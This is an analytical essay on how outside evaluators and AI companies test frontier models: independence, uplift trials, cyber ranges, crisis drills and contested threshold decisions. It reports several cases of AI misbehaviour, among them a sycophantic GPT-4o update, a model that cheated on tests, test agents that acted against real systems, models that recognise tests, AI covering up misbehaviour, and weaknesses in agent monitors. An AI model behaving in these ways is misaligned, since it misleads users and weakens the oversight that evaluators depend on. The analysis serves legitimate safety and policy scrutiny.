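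METR also questioned the scenario itself. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* pointed out that progress could become dangerously fast well before full automation, for example if AI ran every experiment while people still chose the direction. Anthropic redefined the threshold in July, though for a different stated reason.

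METR's expertise also has limits. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning of automation in other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably sound but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. But if each evaluator checks one danger, nobody may be responsible for asking whether the company is testing for the right ones.

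### Helping to write a policy and then testing under it

METR had already tested Anthropic's models when it helped write the company's first framework. The argument for this arrangement is that few others could have done either job. Writing a usable threshold requires knowing what a test can detect, and METR was one of the few groups that had run such tests on leading models. METR also published the basic design, so other companies and critics could use it.

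METR now has a stake in the threshold-based approach it helped create, and it tells readers that many developers have adopted policies built on it. If thresholds turned out to be a poor way to manage the danger, METR would have to criticise its own best-known contribution as well as the companies that give it access. In its study of the early frameworks, the Federation of American Scientists raised the related problem that such policies could reduce the pressure for regulation by making developers look careful.

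METR's later conduct is more reassuring than its starting position. In January 2025 it published an article arguing that testing before release, the kind of evaluation it had been doing itself, was not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous while a company is still using them only internally. METR has since moved towards studying whole companies and their internal use of AI. This work requires much more access, so the change has made METR's criticism more useful but also made METR more dependent on the companies.

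The evaluators also depend on one another. The UK institute helps fund METR and works with it, and METR belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency. In pandemic planning, the four UK governments' agreement on the main risk turned out to rest on a single analysis. Agreement among the three AI evaluators may likewise be weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, though their links don't show that they merely copy one another.

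### Staff who move between companies, evaluators and government

Paul Christiano has worked both for OpenAI and for organizations that test AI models. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He later evaluated frontier models for CAISI and its predecessor. In 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its safety committee, while remaining a senior adviser at CAISI. He has withdrawn from all of CAISI's work on OpenAI and from all its model evaluations. His withdrawal addresses the obvious conflict of interest, but it also deprives CAISI of one of its most experienced people in the area where it needs him most.

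In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry as a whole was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. In the comments, a researcher who had also been affiliated with OpenAI argued that AI companies had "captured" the field of AI safety. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice for influence inside powerful institutions, as long as others stayed independent.

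Readers also asked about money and about OpenAI's former exit agreement, which barred departing staff from criticising the company. Christiano confirmed that he had signed it and had not discussed it publicly before. He said he had held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still held none.

One career can't show how often people move between AI companies and evaluators, and neither group appears to publish figures. Some movement is unavoidable in a small field, since people learn how frontier models work mainly by building them. But an evaluator who hopes to join a developer later may avoid offending it. Figures on moves in each direction, and on how long people wait between jobs, would help outsiders judge this risk.

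### Whether evaluators publish findings that companies dislike

METR has published several findings that the developer concerned would probably have preferred to avoid. In its review of the February risk report, METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate, although Anthropic could have vetoed publication. In March 2026 it reported new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and in October, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, it reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's. METR also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models covered by the August report had already crossed an early warning threshold.

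METR's published review is good evidence against simple capture. Outsiders can't always tell when a company has blocked a report, but Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the spring that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if none had appeared. The review also improved Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had written that no survey participant thought the model met the threshold, although one participant had never directly answered the question. METR pointed this out and expected Anthropic to correct it.

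However, none of these findings blocked a product release. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low in the February report and low in the August one, and it did not think Sol had reached OpenAI's top threshold. It considered Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. The February review came months after Opus 4.6's release, so it could not have affected the decision to release the model. METR's judgements may well have been correct, but they don't show whether it could publish a finding that a model was too dangerous to release if the evidence was confidential and the developer disagreed.

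AI evaluation most resembles the Fukushima case in how evaluators get their information. They rely almost entirely on the developer for information about unreleased models and anything that happens inside the company, and a bad result would harm the developer. In Japan, the regulator also protected the companies' assumptions, including those about blackouts. METR, by contrast, has publicly challenged Anthropic's assumptions. It also hasn't assured anyone that AI is safe in general, so it has less to lose by changing its mind.

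CAISI is closer to the old Japanese regulator because it also belongs to a department that promotes industry, the Commerce Department. The government has also made it the industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. Most of its work is confidential. But the resemblance is structural, and there is no public evidence that CAISI has softened or buried a result to please a developer.

### Standards, funding pools and legal access

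Professional standards for evaluators already exist in outline. METR contributed to one called AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency. Anthropic has its own criteria, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may not meet the condition on dependence if it is read strictly, because it uses free tokens from Anthropic and now its offices too.

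In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, says it is too early to talk of auditing. An auditor checks a company's claims against an agreed standard, and AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to prove or disprove. She wants evaluators to investigate the dangers directly and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then check the reasoning, and a company would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. The UK institute had likewise judged the science too immature to certify a model as safe.

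Cotra's proposal would expand the kind of work METR does, but that doesn't make it wrong. The companies' control over much of the evidence is a bigger difficulty. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which she hoped to avoid.

Another proposal is for developers to pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would choose and pay the evaluators, so that no evaluator had to please a particular client. This would most help evaluators that depend on fees. It would do less for METR, which already has donors and mainly needs access. Whoever ran the fund would also have to decide which dangers to pay for, and if the rules named those dangers in advance, the fund could become another budget tied to the threats it was set up to address.

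Requiring access by law would address the main weakness more directly. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do it, demand access, and fine a company that refuses. The EU's code of practice also commits companies to use independent outside evaluators, chosen by the company, for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't require them to give evaluators access.

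Legally required access has limits too. A company can hand over a model and still be slow to explain how it works, and the UK institute found those explanations essential. Governments also need people with the skills to use this access, and the European AI Office already pays METR for help with methods for assessing loss of control. Security is also a reasonable objection. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a successful attack on an evaluator with access to several companies could expose all of them.

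Governments could go further and place their own evaluators inside AI companies, much as Anthropic has voluntarily hosted METR's staff. If the law guaranteed their access, these evaluators would not have to worry about losing it over a harsh report. Working inside a company for months could still lead them to see risks as their hosts do, and they might hope to be hired there. Rotating them between companies and making them wait before taking a job at one would reduce both problems. The US government would also have to decide whether the evaluators should work for the Commerce Department, as CAISI does, or for a more independent body like the one Japan created after Fukushima.

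## AI safety tests and crisis exercises built on a few scenarios

Even an evaluator with full access to a company's models has to decide which danger to test for. In biology, evaluators usually choose the case of a person with little training, working alone, who asks a model for help making a virus. They try to measure *uplift*, or how much the model adds to what that person could do with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

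### How testers measure help to a novice

The quickest method is to give the model a set of expert-level questions. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But a high score does not show that a beginner could use the answers.

A more direct method is to compare people who have the model with people who don't. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) did this with eight sets of biology problems. Novices using AI were about four times as accurate as novices using only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not drawing on the models' full capability.

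The hardest version of these tests takes place in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks resembling the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a benefit from AI. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

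Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later went through the participants' chat logs and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice on a step that needed no laboratory skill (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Some readers had taken the trial's result as proof that the need for hands-on skill would keep novices from doing harm. Of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials for one task, only 29 went on to use the right materials and method, and 12 of those succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes found in the logs, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. The analysis came out more than a year after the trial ended.

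The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a larger effect on planning. It found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

### A trial with four kinds of weapon

Companies also have to decide in advance how large an effect would require action. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, reports the most recent large trial to compare people with and without a model, which set such a threshold in advance. The trial asked 527 people without specialist training to play an attacker and write a plan. The chemical, biological and radiological plans had to aim for at least 100 casualties, while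 the nuclear task was to obtain material and smuggle it across a border.

Some participants had only a search engine, and some had an unreleased AI model from the start. Others wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model in a second session. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which ones had involved AI.

The team counted the model's help as "material" only if it produced a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure. That improvement also had to appear both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one.

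| Weapon | Material help from the model | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% |
| Biological | No | 19% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% |

After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and its content filter, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when the team repeated the test. This is how a threshold should work, but the rule was demanding. In the chemical trial, the model helped people improve the practical side of existing plans, but this did not count as material because the other conditions were not met. A real attacker might need only one kind of help. The experts also had to estimate each plan's chance of success, since nobody could carry one out.

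A smaller trial followed in November, when the AI company Reflection gave 20 novices five hours to plan the recreation of a dangerous virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Half used Reflection's new model, Beam, and half used Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant. The trial also measured only how much more Beam helps than an existing model. If every company compared its new model with a recent competitor's, many small increases in help could add up to a large one without showing up in any single test.

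### The "lone wolf" criticism

In 2023 the scientist Rocco Casagrande took a dozen test tubes to a White House office building. They held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and he said an AI chatbot had given him the recipe. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) uses this story to show why officials took the danger seriously. Rebecca Hersman is a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson is a biosecurity specialist.

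They argue that AI safety work has since become overly focused on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and gives too little attention to states, organised groups, chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread between people. Making a nerve agent involves different steps from making a virus, so testing whether a model can help with one provides little evidence about the other. Some companies publish pandemic tests without saying whether their models could help with a chemical or explosive attack.

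Amazon's trial supports their point about weapons. The model gave the least help with biology and the most with radiological weapons, so a company that tested only for viruses would have missed the one result that called for action. (Anthropic had dropped radiological risks from its policy five months earlier, though Amazon's result concerns a different model.) But the field is broader than the criticism implies. Amazon's trial covered four kinds of weapon, and the UK institute tests chemistry as well as biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

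Their point about attackers is harder to answer. Even Amazon's trial had participants play a lone attacker with $7,500 for three of the four weapons and a smuggler with $75,000 for the nuclear task. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) likewise observes that many researchers and policymakers focus on the help AI gives non-experts. But OpenAI's 2024 trial included 50 biologists with doctorates, and Anthropic's policy has covered help to state weapons programmes since March 2025.

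Some evidence from real use of the models does not fit the scenario of a beginner. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, recounts five worrying biology cases that Anthropic described in September 2026, in which the users were scientists. These cases do not prove that anyone planned an attack, and scientists may be easier to notice because they ask more specific questions. But they do show that a company watching only for beginners would miss users like these. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents may also let experts try out far more designs than before.

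### Why the death toll is only half an answer

The best reply to Hersman and Nelson is that a pandemic could kill millions of people, while a chemical or explosive attack would probably kill far fewer. Testers have limited staff and money, so they should start with the worst outcome. A model can also help novices more than anyone else, because they know the least.

The following invented numbers illustrate the extent to which this reply holds. Suppose a new model raises the yearly chance of four kinds of attack. Multiplying each added chance by the number of deaths that attack would cause gives the expected additional deaths per year.

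| Invented scenario | Added chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice releases a virus | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| Trained group releases a virus | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| Group uses a chemical weapon | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Lone attacker uses explosives | 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

Suppose the company's limit is 20 expected deaths a year and it tests only for the lone novice with a virus. The model passes with 10, but the total across all scenarios is 112.5. Even if new safeguards eliminated the novice's risk, 102.5 expected deaths a year would remain.

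In this example the reply is right about weapons, because chemicals and explosives together add only 2.5 expected deaths. Nearly all of the missing risk comes from a trained group using the same virus. The death toll is therefore a good reason to test for viruses, but not to assume the attacker is a novice working alone. With other numbers, novices could be the largest risk, since there are far more of them than trained groups. To find out which kind of attacker poses the most risk, testers need separate results for each, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends. The paper expects states to gain less from AI in relative terms, but warns that even a modest gain could matter more when a state already has specialists and advanced laboratories.

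Hersman and Nelson also argue for watching smaller threats, because someone who asks a model about a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. A warning system that responds only to pandemic threats would miss this early sign.

Testing for stronger attackers is difficult. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that evaluators can show a model is safe from misuse only if they are better than the attackers at drawing out its abilities. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not a state, and information about what states can do is classified. Hersman and Nelson therefore want governments and companies to form teams whose members have security clearance. Until such teams exist, testers have a practical reason to keep using novices, who are easier to recruit and imitate.

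It is too early to call the scenario entrenched. Amazon published its broader trial five months after the criticism appeared, and Anthropic reported the scientists' cases only in September. The case for entrenchment will be stronger if companies are still testing mainly for lone novices in a few years.

### Cyber tests that became harder

The UK institute has changed its cyber tests much faster. Its early ones were mostly hacking puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk from the institute, explains that it often had only a short time with a model before release, so it committed early to automated tests. Companies' terms of access therefore influenced what the institute could measure.

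The institute later built ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a range that imitates a small company with weak defences. The institute then designed harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

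According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, a UK cyber test, in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

Unlike the Corps' progress reports in New Orleans, this test became harder within eight months, and the institute published an alarming result. Officials also reacted quickly. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress had changed the risks for every organisation.

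The institute had also changed its methods after a failure of its own. During a cyber test, it had given AI agents internet access so that they had the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

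Some assumptions carried over from the earlier range to the harder one. Zero Energy also has no active defenders who might notice the intruder and shut it out. The models ran with their safeguards switched off, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. The result may therefore overstate the danger to a company with a good security team. It is more informative about the many organisations that have nobody watching their networks at night.

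Leaving out the defenders also prevents the institute from learning how quickly they would detect an AI attacker or what would stop it. Zero Energy ends before anyone responds, while Exercise Cygnus had the opposite gap because it began when the outbreak could no longer be contained.

The range also covers only one organisation at a time. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168, so 1,000 attempts on different networks would cost about $168,000. Security firms that can handle a few break-ins might not cope with hundreds at once. UK health officials missed a similar problem when they rehearsed an outbreak with only 650 contacts to trace.

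Cyber researchers also study weaker attackers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, which the institute commissioned to see how much AI helps people below expert level. Together, the trial and the ranges, which test the model on its own, cover a wider variety of attackers than biology testing does.

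### Crisis exercises and whose scenario they use

Testing a model does not show how officials and companies would cope if the model caused harm. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (July 2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues pointed out that the US National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. They called for response plans and regular drills, and worked through three emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

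All three scenarios resemble dangers that companies were already discussing, but writing them out in detail was still useful. In the loss-of-control scenario, some employees see the danger but don't know which official to contact. The proposed remedies include a staffed government hotline and regular interviews with employees, and both would be cheap. Wasil and colleagues also list the assumptions behind the scenarios, including that AI could greatly speed up AI research. Planners can check such a list every year and change the scenario when an assumption fails.

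In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two exercises with AI companies. Both rehearsed a security incident involving AI systems, a scenario from the agency's own field. The agency drew on them to write a playbook on sharing information about such incidents, which it published in January 2025. The exercises therefore affected plans, but only for the kind of emergency the agency had chosen to rehearse, as was also true of the follow-up to Cygnus.

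Research groups are freer to pick unusual scenarios. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players run companies and governments that compete to build advanced AI. In 2024 its organisers reported on 43 games and concluded that they showed how destabilising a race could be and how much depended on international cooperation. The games are useful as warnings, but they are weak evidence on whether a race will happen, because the designers built the competition into them. Officials also did not have to act on the results.

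Governments do not publish all their exercises, so the public examples may not be typical. An exercise can test the plan itself only if participants can discover that they have prepared for the wrong emergency. For example, the exercise could begin with an ambiguous event and let participants decide what kind of crisis it is.

### Plans for when prevention fails

Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and neglect what to do when prevention fails. A policy may specify which test result should delay a release, but not what the company, its competitors, cloud providers and the government would each do after an accident. UK pandemic planners made the opposite mistake, preparing to cope with an epidemic while giving little thought to stopping it.

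Mengesha gives examples of events for which the policies have no clear trigger or response. In one, a model copies itself outside the company but fails to improve itself, and no one is sure how dangerous it is. In another, a cyberattack disrupts the safety systems of biological laboratories. This attack falls into two risk categories, so each category's team might assume the other was in charge.

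Mengesha's explanation is mainly economic. Everyone benefits if the industry can contain an accident, but the company that pays for standby staff or slows its work bears the cost. Companies may also prefer vague plans because a precise promise limits what they can do later. A company could have an excellent list of dangers and still underinvest in responding to them, so this problem differs from attachment to a founding scenario and would call for a different remedy.

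The criticism is fair but does not apply to every rule. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. Prevention also deserves most of the effort when a failure could be irreversible, as Mengesha accepts. A response plan might be little use if an AI system had completely escaped human control. The case for response planning is much stronger for cyberattacks and misuse, where a fast response could limit the damage.

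Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. Companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in advance what they would do in each scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff could then find gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to shut down a system. Companies that failed to act as promised might lose a financial bond.

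The registry would have made the UK's missing plan for mass contact tracing easier to spot, but only if someone had thought to include a suitable disease. A fixed list would also encourage everyone to prepare for the events on it. Mengesha would address this by having an independent panel with rotating members choose the scenarios and update them after drills and real incidents. The panel would also need the power to remove scenarios, because companies that had spent money preparing for one would have a reason to keep it.

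## How AI companies and evaluators handle results that do not fit

Some evidence will not fit any of the scenarios planners choose, however well they choose them. A senior engineer described the danger in a memo 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, but the memo led to no new instructions before the accident happened. AI companies have since found evidence that did not fit their expectations, and published accounts describe how they handled it.

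### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour known as sycophancy. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. The company trains models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

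Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before launch thought this one felt slightly off. They worried mainly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no release test for it, and it decided to launch the update.

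The user trial was a poor check on this problem because ratings were among its measures. If people rate flattery highly, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and a trial that counts the same ratings will show an improvement. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, so a model could pass and still harm well-meaning people by agreeing with them.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, four days after the release began. It later called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or a troubling personality, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

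OpenAI could have responded to the testers' warning with little effort, by holding the update for a few days and writing a test. But it corrected itself too quickly for this to count as entrenchment. The correction was easy because a company can replace a chatbot's model in a day. OpenAI made it after watching the public use the model, not because of the warning, and a correction at that stage would have come too late if the model had helped someone make a weapon.

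This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If that happened often, overriding the testers was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

### Whether AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic

Anthropic's decision was harder because the evidence was more ambiguous. Under the policy it adopted in July 2026, the company reaches a threshold when its models improve as much in one year as they would previously have improved in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it either observes or expects the doubling.

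In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements in the models.

In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026), the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's report. At that rate, a year of work would produce about 11 days less than two years of progress at the earlier pace. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would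 have been more informative.

METR published its own assessment on 5 November. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
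|---|---|
| Anthropic's private August figures, as METR calculated | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the total pace is 1.9 times the old rate, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That could still satisfy the policy, which requires only that AI cause a substantial part of the doubling. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

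### Why productivity figures can mislead

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff also said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster in their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who prepares an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the computing power to run it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the difference. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they have to do so at more than twice the old rate to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding better methods in turn takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power is fixed, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up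 in labour:

√4 = 2 and √9 = 3

Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times faster to double the overall pace. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find. Her figure is close to the staff's estimate, but it depends on a simple economic model.

The same arithmetic shows why an earlier signal was inconclusive. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He based this on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and he assumed the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, doubling researchers' speed would make methods improve only about 1.4 times as fast in Cotra's model, well short of Anthropic's threshold.

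### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic changed its position within weeks in the filings for its planned public share sale. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

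METR's staff had finished their work at Anthropic by 29 October, so the company could have learned of their findings before changing its filing. METR may have influenced the decision, but the filings do not show that it did. Companies selling shares can also be sued for leaving out important risks, which is another reason to be candid.

Anthropic publicly acknowledged the acceleration in its August report, gave METR the private version, and allowed it to publish its criticism. METR thought it plausible that the models in the report had already crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

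However, the report understated what the company knew. In July the policy already counted expected acceleration, so an estimate close to two should at least have raised the question of whether a doubling was coming. Anthropic took about three months after the report to answer that question publicly. If research was moving at twice the old rate, those three months brought about as much progress as six months had before.

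Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a developer whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic instead declared the threshold met, but the declaration has had few visible effects so far. The policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to look for threats from employees and AI systems. It also sets out plans for security research and more systematic tests of whether models behave as intended. On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

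Outsiders also cannot check the forecasts behind the decision. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but it does not justify withholding the evidence from a regulator bound to secrecy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence.

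On the available evidence, this was a delayed correction. It shows that an outside evaluator can find a problem in a company's assessment and publish it, but it is not yet clear whether the correction changes how the company develops AI.

### Models that recognise a test

Other contrary evidence concerns the tests themselves. A behavioural test is informative only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use, but the written reasoning of recent models sometimes includes remarks that a situation looks like a test. These remarks make good behaviour harder to interpret, though they do not show bad intentions, since many test scenarios are obviously artificial.

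The system cards that developers publish with new models cover whether the models recognise that they are being tested. A common measure is how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, which misses cases where it recognises the test but doesn't mention it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic also weakened internal signals associated with recognising tests and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. Misbehaviour became more common in some cases, but Anthropic still thought the model behaved better than its predecessors.

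Test results can be distorted when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model faces 1,000 tests, recognises 900 and behaves well in all 900, but misbehaves in five of the other 100. Its misbehaviour rate is 0.5% across all the tests, but 5% in those it did not recognise.

All tests: 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5 percent

Tests it did not recognise: 5 ÷ 100 = 5 percent

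A company that reports only the first figure could underestimate the problem tenfold. But the second figure is also uncertain because it is based on five events, and the tests the model did not recognise may differ from the rest in other ways.

Models' ability to recognise tests has affected some outside assessments. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without much more work. Anthropic released the model in February 2026 without a formal assessment from Apollo, and disclosed this in the system card.

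METR reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR agreed that the risk was low but worried that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the evidence about its behaviour.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has since listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report gives several arguments that the model has no severe hidden tendency to misbehave, including tests of its behaviour and experience with earlier models. Anthropic also argues that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if the model did misbehave. This makes the conclusion less dependent on any single test. But earlier models may also have recognised their tests, so the arguments are not fully independent.

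In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe METR's outside check of this part of the report as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report.

No published company assessment appears to have changed from "safe enough" to "not safe enough" because a model recognised that it was being tested. Keeping the verdict may be correct if the other evidence is strong. But companies have not said how much test recognition would make a behavioural test too weak to count, so outsiders can't tell whether any amount would change the verdict. Evidence from ordinary use could help if the records are reliable. In October METR warned that AI systems were beginning to cover up misbehaviour, and recommended that the tools recording their actions be protected as critical security equipment.

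### How quickly warnings reach somebody who can act

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days after discovering one, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Companies that sign the European code of practice agree to make a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

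These deadlines are far shorter than 13 months, but they would probably not have applied to any of the three AI episodes. A flattering chatbot and faster research are not critical safety incidents under California's law. The law covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. However, it excludes such behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. This exception prevents a flood of reports about staged tests, but the state may not learn of a warning that appears only in testing.

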